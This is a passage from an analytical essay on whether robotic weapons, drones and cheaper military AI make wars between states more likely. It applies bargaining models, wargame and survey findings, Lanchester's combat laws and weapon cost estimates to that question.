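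A bases its offer on the costs it expects, which may be wrong. Suppose A expects war to cost it 0.05, but B would respond to the robots by bombing A's cities, as Gartzke fears, bringing A's cost back to 0.15. If B's cost is also 0.15, C is still 0.3, and a well-informed A would accept a 25 percent risk of war. If A overlooks the bombing, it makes the lower offer that would be right if C were 0.2. The risk is then 50 percent, so robots can make war more likely without reducing its actual cost.

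Even the financial savings are uncertain. In *Killer drones*, Sauer and Schörnig (2012) write that drones look cheap because they need no life-support systems, have simpler airframes, and use pilots who cost less to train. But they also cite a report that a single Predator or Reaper, both American armed drones, needed as many as 170 people to launch, control, recover and repair it and to handle its images. The saving is clearer when an enemy destroys the aircraft. Lin-Greenberg puts the price of a Predator at just over $4 million, against $17 million for a crewed reconnaissance plane with similar abilities, and notes that the support staff survive the loss of a drone.

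A RAND dissertation distinguishes the cost of fighting from the cost of mobilising. It argues that autonomous weapons could encourage competitors of the United States to use force by improving their prospects of success, lowering the economic costs of war and increasing the political benefits of fighting. It describes each effect as marginal and not guaranteed. It recommends that the United States improve its own chances of winning and reduce the cost of mobilising rather than the cost of fighting.

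Cheaper mobilisation might deter an attack by making outside intervention seem more likely. Suppose an aggressor would gain 0.2 by attacking a neighbour if the United States stayed out, but would lose 0.3 if it intervened. If the aggressor puts the chance of intervention at 30 percent, attacking is worth (0.7 × 0.2) − (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.05. If cheaper US mobilisation convinces the aggressor that the chance is 50 percent, attacking is worth −0.05, and the aggressor is better off not attacking. The effect depends on whose forces become cheaper, since an aggressor that could also mobilise more cheaply would have more to gain from attacking.

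### The dispute over whether costs deter

Scholars have disputed whether the costs of war deter it at all. The argument began with trade. War usually interrupts trade, so countries that trade a lot have more to lose by fighting. Gartzke, Li and Boehmer argued in *Investing in the Peace* (2001) that this loss cannot prevent disputes. If one country knows that another would lose trade in a war, it will demand correspondingly more, and the other will be as likely to refuse as before. They thought that trade reduces conflict because a government can show its resolve by threatening to cut trade instead of by using force.

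Polachek and Xiang (2008), in *How Opportunity Costs Decrease the Probability of War*, found that this argument mistakenly leaves out A's own trade. A would also lose from a war, so it has a reason to make an offer B is less likely to refuse. In their model, A knows B's strength but not B's cost of war, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If A's own cost is c₁, the chance of war without trade is (1 − c₁)/2. If trade is worth b₁ to A and b₂ to B, and war would end it, the chance falls to (1 − c₁ − b₁ − b₂)/2, or to zero if that figure is negative.

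Gartzke and his co-authors rework an example from the earlier article, in which two states dispute $100 and each has an even chance of winning. War would cost A $20 and B anything from $0 to $40. They have A offer B $30, which B refuses half the time and which is worth $50 to A on average. A would do better to offer $40, which B refuses only a quarter of the time, for an average of $52.50.

Now suppose trade is worth $10 to each state. Gartzke and his co-authors have A cut its offer to $20, which leaves the chance of war at one half. That offer is worth $60 to A on average, but an offer of $40 is worth $70 because B always accepts it. The chance of war therefore falls from 25 percent to zero. Polachek and Xiang are right about the arithmetic. The same mistake weakened Gartzke's comparison of war with a coin toss.

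In this model, whether cheaper fighting has the opposite effect to trade depends on whose costs fall. If only A's cost falls, from $20 to $10, the chance of war without trade rises from 25 to 37.5 percent. If machines halve everyone's costs, so that B's could be anything from $0 to $20, the chance stays at 25 percent. A risks less by making a low offer, but it also has less to gain from one, because it is less uncertain about B's costs. Halving costs doesn't reduce A's uncertainty about who would win in the same way. A general fall in costs is therefore more dangerous when governments hide their strength than when they hide how much a war would hurt them.

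There is some evidence that costs deter war. *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade* examines conflicts between countries from 1962 to 2014. To separate the effect of trade on conflict from the reverse, it uses changes in trade that resulted from advances in air transport relative to shipping. More trade significantly reduced both the probability and the intensity of military conflict. This fits the idea that costs deter war, although trade could also reduce conflict by improving signals of resolve. In *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022), people played a laboratory bargaining game in which one player was becoming stronger. High fighting costs could almost eliminate wars, depending on the stronger player's first offer. Neither study tested robots, and a government may weigh lost trade differently from lost soldiers.

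### Frequent but inconclusive conflicts

*Blood and robots* predicts that cheaper conflict will be more frequent but less decisive. That makes costs important, which is hard to reconcile with the 2001 claim that they cannot deter disputes. Gartzke also expects automation to strengthen ground forces more than other parts of the military, reversing an earlier trend. He expects it to weaken inhibitions against attacking civilians as well.

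Gartzke expects conflicts to settle less because cheap fighting reveals little. In bargaining theory, a war can end once fighting has taught both sides enough about their strength and resolve to agree on terms. A battle between two robot armies would show whose machines are better but not how much suffering either government would accept, since both built the machines to avoid suffering. The loser could refuse to concede and build more robots. Gartzke compares this with the bombing of Iraq in 1991, which destroyed a great deal of property but did not persuade Saddam Hussein to leave Kuwait.

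The winner of the robot battle might then threaten factories or people to force a settlement. A weaker side with no robots would have a similar incentive from the start, because it could not find enemy soldiers to kill. Gartzke cites the precedent of Somalia, where the deaths of 18 Americans persuaded President Clinton to withdraw.

The prediction of more frequent conflict is uncertain. Gartzke also argues that weaker states will have to give in to states with robots if they are unwilling to attack civilians. In that case, he expects automation mainly to change which disputes lead to the use of force. He expects some disputes to end peacefully because everyone can see who would win, and governments to use force over matters they previously considered marginal. In the bargaining model, this happens when robots greatly strengthen one side and everyone knows it. The total number of conflicts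 could then rise or fall.

Gartzke acknowledges that every war so far has had human combatants, so he relies on reasoning and analogy. His examples of one-sided automated combat are American drone operations in Pakistan, Yemen and elsewhere. Those campaigns targeted armed groups, and a government that readily orders such strikes may still be very reluctant to start a war with another state.

### Cheap force and resolve

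Lindsay noted that a government that sends only machines may seem to lack resolve. Gartzke adds that such a government may have joined the fight only because fighting was cheap. An opponent might then hold out, hoping that a few casualties would make the government withdraw.

The political scientist Amy Zegart disagrees. According to Stanford's account of her research, between 2015 and 2017 she surveyed 259 experienced foreign military officers attending the National Defense University and the Naval War College in the United States. She concluded that costly signals, such as sending ground troops, are less credible than scholars had assumed. She argues that as wars grow longer and less conclusive, resolve is more about sustaining a fight than starting one, and that a state with armed drones can sustain a fight cheaply.

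A simple example suggests that both may be right. Suppose troops cost $20 million a month and drones $2 million, and a government will spend no more on a fight than the issue is worth to it. A government that values the issue at $10 million would not pay for a month of fighting with troops but could use drones for five months, so sending troops is better evidence that a government cares about the issue. A government that values the issue at $100 million could fight for five months with troops or 50 months with drones. An opponent able to hold out for a year could outlast the troops but not the drones.

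These effects push in opposite directions. Drones make an opponent more likely to resist when it should concede if they leave it unsure how much a government cares, but they give it more reason to settle early if they convince it that the attacks will continue. Zegart's argument applies to states with armed drones facing states without them, and to advanced drones that were still in development when she wrote. It is weaker when both sides have drones, because the opponent can also keep fighting cheaply. The officers were also answering a survey, and governments may judge threats differently in a crisis.

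### Casualties and public restraint

Gartzke's claim that safe soldiers leave a government freer to use force has a long history. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens who had to fight a war and pay for it would be very cautious about starting one. Sauer and Schörnig apply this to drones and argue that fear of casualties makes democracies careful about war but also eager to buy weapons that avoid casualties. A 2011 survey of the world's armed forces listed 34 countries as owning medium or heavy drones, and they count 24 of these as democracies. They acknowledge that wealth explains part of this pattern, but even rich countries must choose what to buy with limited budgets.

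Sauer and Schörnig draw on research suggesting that the public will tolerate heavy losses in a war for national survival but far fewer in a war of choice, such as a humanitarian intervention. Replacing soldiers with machines should therefore have the most effect on decisions to fight wars of choice. A belief in universal human rights may also lead democracies to fight such wars against governments that violate those rights. Drones appear to let them do so without risking their own soldiers and, if the strikes are precise enough, without killing many civilians.

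Sauer and Schörnig's main example is the 2011 intervention in Libya. The Obama administration argued that it did not need authorisation from Congress because the operation was limited and involved no American ground forces, and so put no American lives at risk. This shows how a government can use low risk to its own forces to avoid a political check. But crewed aircraft also took part, and the United States was fighting a much weaker state, so the example does not isolate the effect of drones. Sauer and Schörnig say they are painting a broad picture, and they do not test whether countries with drones start more wars.

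Studies of attitudes give their argument some support. Lin-Greenberg cites research showing that American presidents, security officials and the public are more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft. His earlier dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019), studied decisions to begin military operations through wargames and through survey experiments with officers and members of the public. He concluded that drones make governments more willing to use force in a crisis, mainly because no friendly personnel can die, so leaders risk less at home.

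Studies other than those Sauer and Schörnig rely on suggest that the public cares more about a war's aims and chances of success than about casualties. RAND's null result on Russian public support also counts against the idea that lower risks for soldiers automatically mean more support for war. It doesn't refute Sauer and Schörnig, whose argument concerns democracies, and a different scenario might have produced a different result.

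People can approve of a drone mission, which risks a machine, without approving of a war that may put the whole country at risk. To judge whether drones make war more likely, we therefore need to know what happens after a government sends them.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Lin-Greenberg studied this with wargames. He recruited 28 people with military experience, half of whom had worked with air defences or drones, and randomly assigned them to seven teams of three to five. Each team acted as a group of American military planners and had 30 minutes to recommend to a senior commander how to respond. The teams did not play against an opponent.

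In the scenario, the United States supports a fictional country called Dakastan in a territorial dispute with its neighbour, Katunia. Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage falls inside Katunia. All seven teams received the same scenario, except that four learned the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three learned it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died.

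| What the team did or discussed | Four teams that lost a drone | Three teams that lost a crew |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Recommended a recovery operation | 1, if it was easy | 2 |
| Worried that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worried that a weak response would harm America's reputation | 3 | 2 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

The teams that lost a drone proposed public condemnation, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights and displays of force near the border. Several participants worried that doing nothing would invite attacks on crewed aircraft. But they thought a strike was out of proportion to the loss of a machine, and one team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator."

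The teams that lost a crew were angrier and more willing to take risks, but they too tried to limit the response. One recommended a strike on a single missile site by an aircraft that would stay over Dakastan. Another chose to target military hangars, hoping to avoid casualties. Their plans could have led to a war, but the strikes they proposed were limited.

Seven teams is a very small sample, and Lin-Greenberg does not treat the results as a statistical test. Still, if the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that all three would be in the group that lost a crew.

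The wargames could not show whether the teams reacted to the four deaths or to the loss of a crewed aircraft itself. Lin-Greenberg separated these in a survey experiment with 158 American military officers. Each officer read that either a drone or a crewed aircraft had been shot down. In the crewed versions, the pilot had been killed, captured or rescued. The officers then chose from five increasingly severe responses: no action, a diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of force, or a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived, so deaths do not fully explain the difference.

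All of these participants had military backgrounds and were responding on behalf of the United States. Elected leaders might pay more attention to public opinion, and a country with only a few drones might care more about losing one. Lin-Greenberg also expects restraint to weaken if an opponent keeps shooting drones down, particularly if the losses start to keep a military from doing its work.

Some real incidents fit the experimental results. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia denied losing an aircraft and took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and the pilot died. Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria and imposed sanctions on Turkey, but the two countries did not go to war. In 2019 Iran shot down an American drone worth $130 million. President Trump stressed that nobody had been on board, and the United States responded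 with a cyberattack. These incidents differed in more than the type of aircraft, which is why the experiments are useful.

### From strikes to wars

Lin-Greenberg concludes that the spread of drones will produce more military confrontations, but that these are unlikely to escalate. Whether this means more or fewer wars depends on how large each effect is. Opponents may also be more willing to fire at drones if they expect little retaliation, and Lin-Greenberg found evidence of this in another wargame.

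Suppose a government would fly 20 missions with crewed aircraft during a series of crises. If its opponents shoot down one in ten and half of those losses lead to retaliatory strikes, it loses two aircraft and there is one round of strikes. With drones, the government flies 60 missions and its opponents shoot down one in five, so it loses 12. The average number of rounds of strikes falls to 0.6 if one loss in 20 leads to retaliation, but rises to 1.2 if one in ten does. Drones can therefore be much less likely to cause escalation each time one is shot down and still cause more of it overall. Lin-Greenberg's experiments did not measure all of these rates, and even a round of strikes is some way short of a war.

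The loss of a single aircraft is also a poor measure of C, which covers everything both sides would lose in a war. A government can afford to lose a $4 million drone and still expect a war to kill thousands of its people. In that case, drones make reconnaissance flights and isolated strikes cheaper but hardly change the bargaining range. The threshold for war would fall as the formula predicts only if machines reduced the losses both governments expect from the whole war, including any attacks on their cities.

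Even if a drone's owner acts with restraint, the country it flies over may not. In *Armed UAVs in conflict escalation and inter-State crisis*, a 2018 paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Woodhams and Borrie point out that a government may not be able to tell whether an approaching drone is armed and may assume the worst. It may also misread an accident as deliberate. In December 2017, an unarmed Indian drone crossed the disputed border with China after a technical failure. China accused India of invading its airspace, but diplomats settled the matter.

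An incident two months later was more serious. Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then attacked the Iranian forces in Syria that it held responsible. During the attack, a Syrian missile apparently brought down an Israeli F-16. Iran had lost only a machine, as in Lin-Greenberg's wargames, but Israel, whose airspace the drone had entered, escalated. It sent crewed aircraft and so put pilots at risk, when the absence of that risk is supposed to make drone incidents easier to contain.

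## When arming becomes cheaper

Fearon's basic model leaves out what states spend on their armed forces in peacetime. This does not matter if both states would spend as much after a war as before it. But if a war would remove the threat that made them arm, staying at peace means continuing to pay for military spending that the war would end.

Robotic aircraft can make both peace and war more attractive. An air force with no pilots to train spends less in peacetime and loses fewer people in battle.

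### Costly peace

In *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, Coe (2012) calls a peace "costly" when states take steps short of war that destroy some of what they could otherwise enjoy. Arming is one such step, because the people and factories that serve an army can't produce anything else. Coe argues that war must follow if states expect peace to destroy more than war would. Peace then leaves less to share than war does, so no division can give both sides as much as they expect to get by fighting.

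Suppose A and B dispute territory worth $100 billion. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost each of them $10 billion. To deter the other, each must spend $1.5 billion a year on arms for the next ten years, but a war would end the need for this spending. Ignoring interest, peace leaves them $70 billion after they have spent $30 billion on arms, or $35 billion each if they divide the territory equally. War is worth $40 billion to each, since an even chance of winning the territory is worth $50 billion and fighting costs $10 billion. Both therefore prefer to fight, although they agree on the odds and neither is growing stronger.

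| Ten years of arming, both sides | Fighting a war, both sides | Total value of peace | Total value of war | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $20 billion | $70 billion | $80 billion | War |
| $15 billion | $20 billion | $85 billion | $80 billion | Peace |
| $15 billion | $10 billion | $85 billion | $90 billion | War |

Halving the price of arms removes the reason to fight, as the second row shows, but then halving the cost of fighting as well restores it.

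The bargaining range leads to the same result. Let M be the combined arming costs that a war would save the two sides, as a share of the prize. Each side now needs a larger share of the prize to make up for its own arming costs, so the width of the range falls from C to C − M. In the first row, C is 0.2 and M is 0.3, so there is no range.

Arming can make war more likely even when it costs less than a war. In the one-offer model, A now risks losing only C − M by making a low offer, so the chance of war becomes 1 − (C − M)/w. With w at 0.4 and C at 0.3, the chance is 25 percent if M is zero and 50 percent if M is 0.1. If cheaper weapons halve M to 0.05, the chance falls to 37.5 percent.

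All this assumes that a war would end the spending. Coe counts any arming that continues afterwards as part of the cost of the war. If A and B in the first row had to keep spending half as much as before, a war would cost them a total of $35 billion, and they would be better off staying at peace. Gartzke expects wars between machines to settle little. If he is right, fighting one would be a poor way to end arms spending.

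A and B would do better still if they both disarmed. Coe argues that they don't because of the same problems that make other bargains fail. Each has private information, and neither can trust the other not to rearm, perhaps in secret. His theory therefore adds to Fearon's explanations by helping to explain why states with these problems sometimes fight instead of continuing to arm.

Coe's main example is the 2003 Iraq War, which he attributes to the cost of maintaining the balance of power between the United States and Iraq after the Gulf War. But the American government justified the invasion by pointing to Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, which suggests a preventive war. The two explanations are hard to separate, since the United States contained Iraq partly to keep it from acquiring such weapons.

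Coe also concludes that outsiders who make a war more expensive, for instance by threatening sanctions, may prevent it and still leave both sides worse off. If they raised the cost of war in the first row to $35 billion, A and B would stay at peace but share $70 billion instead of the $80 billion they expected from war.

### What arming and war have cost

Whether this matters in practice depends on how much arming costs compared with war. Coe and Dalton estimate in *Arming Costs Humanity More Than War* that from 1960 to 2008 arming cost at least three times as much as war, including civil war. They measure the cost of arming by governments' military spending, which probably understates it because conscripts may be paid less than the value of the work they would otherwise have done.

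The cost of war is harder to measure. Coe and Dalton start with battle deaths and value each life at 150 times the average income in the dead person's country. This is roughly the value implied by the extra pay people accept for dangerous work. The researchers then multiply by a factor that covers all other costs, such as injuries, civilian deaths, damaged buildings and lost production. In a country with an average income of $10,000, for example, 1,000 battle deaths would count as $1.5 billion, and a factor of 10 would bring the total to $15 billion.

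Coe and Dalton have calculated this factor for only two cases. It is about 10 for Iraq in its war with Iran in the 1980s, and about 34 for the United States in the Iraq War. For other countries, they estimate it from average income, because richer armies use more equipment per soldier and so lose more of it for each death. The Iraqi and American armies were both unusually well equipped for their countries' incomes, so Coe and Dalton expect their estimates for other wars to be too high.

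If the factor rises in a straight line with income, arming cost between 2.95 and 3.49 times as much as war. The ratio is about 2 if every country is assigned the highest factor consistent with the two known cases, and between 1.09 and 1.23 if much of the military spending during wars is also counted as a cost of war. "At least three times" therefore describes the most favourable of the paper's calculations, although arming cost more than war in all of them.

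The paper is an unfinished draft, and Coe and Dalton call its finding tentative. It covers a period without a full-scale war between great powers, and one such war could reverse the ratio. A worldwide total also doesn't show how many pairs of states would save money by fighting. Most countries arm against several possible threats, so defeating one rival would eliminate only part of their military spending.

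### Quantity against quality

AI could make arming cheaper by letting armies replace a few excellent weapons with many simple ones. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report (Burdette et al., 2026), recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI to take advantage of greater numbers. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the report's main example, in which an air force of 950 simpler drones defeats one of 300 advanced autonomous fighters, even though each fighter is nine times as effective as a drone.

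The result follows from Lanchester's square law, which the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised during the First World War. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives it from two assumptions about a battle between R red units and G green units. Each red unit destroys r green units in a given time, and each green unit destroys g red units. The two sides therefore lose units at the rates

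dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR.

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle. If this quantity is positive at the start, red can't run out of units first, so red wins. A side's strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its number of units. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also has more units that the enemy must destroy.

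In RAND's example, the advanced fighters have a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000, and the simpler drones have a strength of 950² = 902,500. The difference, 92,500, stays constant, so when the last of the 300 fighters is shot down, about 304 drones remain and about 646 have been lost.

RAND's example of the ninefold advantage is from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D, a propeller-driven fighter. P-51Ds could have cancelled that advantage by outnumbering the jets three to one. RAND suggests that no side is likely to gain much more than a ninefold advantage against a capable opponent.

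In general, a force that is a ninth as effective per aircraft needs three times as many aircraft, so it is cheaper only if each one costs less than a third as much. RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. At that ratio, 950 robotic fighters would cost about as much as 202 J-20s. Besides saving on equipment for a pilot, an air force could store robotic fighters for years like missiles and test them occasionally, whereas pilots need constant training. The saving in training and upkeep reduces the cost of peace.

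The square law applies only when units can aim at any enemy and switch targets after destroying one, and when neither side receives reinforcements. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) distinguishes this kind of fighting from hand-to-hand combat and indirect fire, where strength rises only in proportion to numbers. Under this proportional rule, the advanced fighters would have a strength of 9 × 300 = 2,700 against the drones' 950, and would win with about 194 fighters left. So the drones would lose if, for instance, they could enter the battle only a few at a time.

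Davis (2025) adds in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that the square law assumes continuous fire, while missiles and attack drones arrive in salvos that a defender can intercept. A defence that can stop 40 missiles will stop all of a salvo of 40 but let through 20 of a salvo of 60. A weaker force that fires first can therefore destroy a stronger one, and gathering forces in one place can make them easier to destroy. Cheap weapons that can overwhelm a defence still have an advantage, but an army can't use the square law to calculate how many it needs.

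Analysts also disagree about whether drones are the best use of a fixed budget. The Financial Times' *From 'Top Gun' to Ghost Bats* (2026) reported on an assessment of drone wingmen, uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside piloted jets, by the British defence institute RUSI. RUSI said that most combinations produce a "less effective force mix" than spending the same money on weapons and decoys for the jets.

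### What drones and interceptors cost

The savings differ greatly between small attack drones and larger aircraft. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* gives an official estimate of $25–30 million for an American drone wingman. Live in the Future, a minor website, puts the first version at the lower end of that range and estimates that its successor will cost about $15 million. The Shahed and Patriot prices below are from Horowitz and Kahn (2026).

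| Weapon | Approximate unit price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Shahed-136 one-way attack drone | $20,000–50,000 | Horowitz and Kahn |
| Patriot interceptor | $4 million | Horowitz and Kahn |
| American drone wingman, second version | $15 million | Live in the Future |
| American drone wingman, first version | $25–30 million | CSIS |
| F-35A crewed fighter | $82.5 million | Live in the Future |

If an F-35A were nine times as effective as a drone wingman, three wingmen would match it under the square law. They would cost $75 million at the lower estimate, slightly less than the F-35A, but $90 million at the higher one. A modest cost overrun would eliminate the saving. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the Air Force's choice of a complex design for the first version will raise costs and cause delays.

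Small drones have a much larger price advantage. Davis calculates that the price of one Javelin anti-tank missile would pay to build more than 130 first-person-view drones, which pilots steer through an onboard camera. If one drone in ten succeeds, the same money buys 13 successful attacks. He reports that Ukraine can afford to make four million drones a year, and that one Ukrainian firm makes more than 30,000 a month. American factories make 50,000 standard 155 mm artillery shells a month.

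Crewed aircraft are at the other extreme. Layton (2026) argues in *The New Heterogenous Air Force Model* that factories build them too slowly to replace losses before a great-power war is decided.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that the important question about military AI is whether it lowers the cost of damaging an opponent's most valuable assets. A weapon that does this can raise the opponent's costs of arming. At $35,000 each, 1,000 Shahed drones cost $35 million. A defender using one Patriot interceptor per drone would need $3.2 billion worth of missiles to stop 800 of them. Cheap attack drones could therefore increase M, because they raise the defender's costs by far more than they lower the attacker's.

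But defenders have cheaper options. Vernon notes in *Imagining the Drone Air Force* that slow propeller-driven drones are easy to shoot down with guns on trucks or helicopters, or with small interceptor drones. If each interception cost $50,000, stopping 800 Shaheds would cost $40 million. So the effect of attack drones on the cost of peace depends heavily on how quickly defenders find a cheap response.

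### More weapons for the same money

Even if every weapon becomes cheaper, states may not spend less. Davis compares drones to coal in the nineteenth century. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines increased the demand for coal, because cheaper power led people to use more of it. If the price of a drone falls by 90 percent, an army that buys five times as many spends half as much as before, but an army that buys 20 times as many spends twice as much.

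Rivalry makes larger purchases more likely. Imagine that A and B each own 1,000 drones when the price halves. Each could replace its drones for half the money, but either would gain an advantage if it alone bought more. Both may end up with 2,000 drones and the same odds of winning, while spending as much as before. In that case, M has not fallen and peace still costs the same.

A war could now do more damage, which raises C and widens the bargaining range. That should make war less likely. But Coe and Dalton point out that large existing forces also reduce the additional cost of going to war, because states have already paid for much of what they need. The net effect depends on whether the extra drones add more to the expected damage than they save in wartime purchases. Any war that does occur will probably be deadlier.

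An agreement to limit numbers could prevent the extra spending. Coe and Dalton note that governments generally complied with the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s in peacetime, then abandoned them in the Second World War. A similar treaty on small drones would be harder to enforce, because drones that fit in a backpack are much harder for inspectors to count than battleships.

### Military spending and later conflict

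Past changes in military budgets give some idea of how larger forces affect the risk of war. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) covers 161 countries over 75 years and 299 conflicts, each with at least 25 battle deaths a year. A country was in a conflict in 26 percent of the study's annual observations, but in a conflict between states in only 3 percent.

They compared each country with itself over time, so permanent features such as a hostile neighbour would not affect the result. They also removed changes common to all countries in a given year and allowed for whether the country had been in conflict the year before. They then tested whether higher spending in one year went with more or less conflict in that year and in each of the next 20.

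Before these adjustments, a 12 percent rise in spending, the average size of a year-to-year change, was associated with a 0.5 percentage point higher risk of conflict in the same year. With the adjustments, the short-run effect was close to zero, and ten years later the risk was about 2 percent lower than average, or roughly half a percentage point below the average of 26 percent. The risk was still lower after 20 years.

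A longer build-up had a larger effect. Benmelech and Monteiro estimate that raising spending by 12 percent a year for ten years would reduce the risk by 8.3 percent, from 26 to about 24 percent. By then, however, the country would be spending more than three times as much as when it started.

The effects on the fighting were clearer. When all the participants in a conflict together spent 12 percent more, annual battle deaths rose by 1.8 percent, an average of about 22 deaths. A country that raised its own spending by 12 percent suffered 3.4 percent fewer deaths and was 0.52 percent more likely to win. Benmelech and Monteiro conclude that making war more costly does little to prevent it. They suggest this is because conflicts tend to continue once begun.

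For wars between states, the evidence of any deterrent effect is weak. In the country data, the whole decline came from conflicts with rebels and other non-state groups. The researchers also studied pairs of countries that had been in conflict at least once and found that the two countries' combined spending had no significant effect on direct fighting. When they added indirect conflict, such as one country supporting the other's enemies, an 11 percent rise in spending reduced the risk by about 5 percent ten years later. Because the average risk for these pairs was only 2 percent, that is a reduction of about a tenth of a percentage point. This effect was no longer significant when they included pairs that had never been in conflict.

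A 12 percent rise in spending went with a 3.6 percent lower long-run risk of conflict in democracies, but a 0.84 percent higher risk in autocracies. Benmelech and Monteiro attribute the difference to democracies being less likely to arm for an attack.

Governments often arm because they expect a conflict, which makes military spending look more dangerous than it is. Benmelech and Monteiro therefore think the true reduction in risk may be larger than they estimate. However, they measure whether a conflict was under way in a given year, not whether one began. Spending that helped a government defeat rebels sooner would look the same in their data as spending that prevented a rebellion.

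The findings offer little support for the claim that the cost of arming often drives states to war, since heavier spending was not followed by more wars between states. But the test is rough, because the costly-peace argument applies only when a war could eliminate the rival, and where it does apply, deterrence may have offset the effect.

The study also measures spending rather than the number of weapons, and the two may diverge as drones become cheaper. If the price of a drone halved, a country that cut its drone budget by 12 percent could still buy 76 percent more drones than before.

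## When weaker states catch up

A drone that costs a few tens of thousands of dollars can let a poor country strike targets it once needed an air force to reach. If such weapons improve its chance of beating a richer rival, the two countries move towards parity, or roughly equal power. Scholars have long disagreed about whether parity is safer than preponderance, in which one side has a large advantage.

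The balance-of-power school holds that parity is safer because neither side can expect an easy victory, so both limit their demands. The preponderance school replies that a much stronger state can get what it wants without fighting, and that its weaker rival would be foolish to resist. In *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, Powell (1996) points out that each school stresses only one of two effects. A state that becomes weaker is more willing to accept any given demand, but its rival also demands more.

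### Power and benefits

Powell argues that the danger depends on the gap between what a state has and what it could expect to win. Suppose B, the weaker state, holds 0.3 of a disputed territory and would win a war with probability 0.3. Fighting would bring it 0.3 on average, minus its losses from the fighting, so it has no reason to attack. Cheap weapons then raise its chance of winning to 0.5. If its losses would be 0.1, fighting is now worth 0.4, and B would rather fight than keep its 0.3. If its losses would be 0.25, fighting is worth only 0.25, and B would still rather keep its 0.3.

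A could satisfy B by raising its share to 0.4, but in Powell's model, as in Fearon's example, A doesn't know B's cost. The two states can exchange offers for as long as they like, and either can attack at any point. Powell proves that a dissatisfied state never makes a counteroffer. A will never offer more than it needs to satisfy the toughest opponent it might face, so B gains nothing by holding out and either accepts A's offer or attacks.

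In the case that Powell works out in full, each side's cost could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. If g is the gap between a state's chance of winning and its share, then

chance of war = g − g² if g is at most 0.5, and 25 percent if g is larger.

B's gap is 0.2. If A's own cost is below 0.6, A concedes nothing, because it prefers a 20 percent risk of attack to a certain loss of territory. If A's cost is higher, it concedes some territory, and the risk averages 10 percent. The overall chance of war is (0.6 × 20) + (0.4 × 10) = 16 percent.

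The table shows what happens when B's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.5, for different shares of the territory.

| Share B already holds | Chance of war at odds of 0.3 | Chance of war at odds of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 24% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 24% | 16% |

The two states end at parity in every row, but the risk of war rises in the first two rows and falls in the last two. A state has more reason to attack when it holds less territory than its new strength could win. When a small state holds more than it could win, its neighbour has a reason to attack, and cheap weapons for the small state weaken that reason. Drones should therefore be safer when they go to a country that wants to keep its territory than when they go to one that wants territory back.

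The percentages depend on the range of costs that Powell chose, but his central result is more general. For any two states that don't enjoy gambling, the risk of war is lowest when the division of power matches the division of benefits. He assumes that both sides agree on the odds of winning and that a settlement leaves those odds unchanged.

### When demands adjust

The two effects of a shift in power can also offset each other. *How a War Ends* (Wittman 1979) applied this idea to wars already under way, where a better chance of winning does not necessarily make a settlement more likely. Fearon showed that they can also cancel out before a war.

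The one-offer model gives the same result, since its formula for the chance of war, 1 − C/w, doesn't include B's average strength. Suppose C is 0.3 and A thinks B's chance of winning is between 0.1 and 0.5. A offers B 0.25 of the prize, and there is a 25 percent chance that B is strong enough to refuse. If new weapons raise that range to between 0.3 and 0.7, A offers 0.2 more, or 0.45, and the chance that B refuses and war follows is still 25 percent.

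Powell gets a different answer because in his model the existing division continues unless somebody attacks. A can therefore refuse to concede and hope that B will tolerate it. While A refuses, every improvement in B's odds of winning raises the risk of war. Once A starts conceding, it adjusts its concessions to B's strength, and Wittman's offset applies. The risk stops rising at a gap of 0.5 because beyond that point even the toughest A concedes something. A state that is catching up is thus most dangerous to a rival that won't renegotiate the existing division.

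Parity can also make war more expensive. In a standard model where each side chooses how hard to fight, a side that is a third as effective as its opponent wins a quarter of the time, and the two sides together spend 37.5% of the prize's value on the war. Equally effective sides spend 50%, because extra effort matters most in an even contest. Catching up can therefore make war less likely by raising C, even though it makes the weaker side more demanding.

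### The statistical record

Early statistical studies of the question contradicted each other. Of those Powell surveyed, one found parity safer, two found preponderance safer, and two found no significant relationship. Another found parity safer in the nineteenth century but more dangerous in the twentieth. The political scientist Edward Mansfield found war least likely when power was either very even or very uneven. Stuart Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992), which compared pairs of states from 1816 to 1965, found war more likely when neither state was overwhelmingly stronger.

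Powell suggests that the results conflict because researchers left out the existing division of benefits. A researcher who recorded only the odds in the table above would find parity safe in one pair of countries and dangerous in another. But it is hard to measure how satisfied a government is with what it has. In *Regions of War and Peace*, the political scientist Lemke included dissatisfaction as well as parity and found that both were associated with war in Africa, the Far East, the Middle East and South America, though more strongly in some regions than in others.

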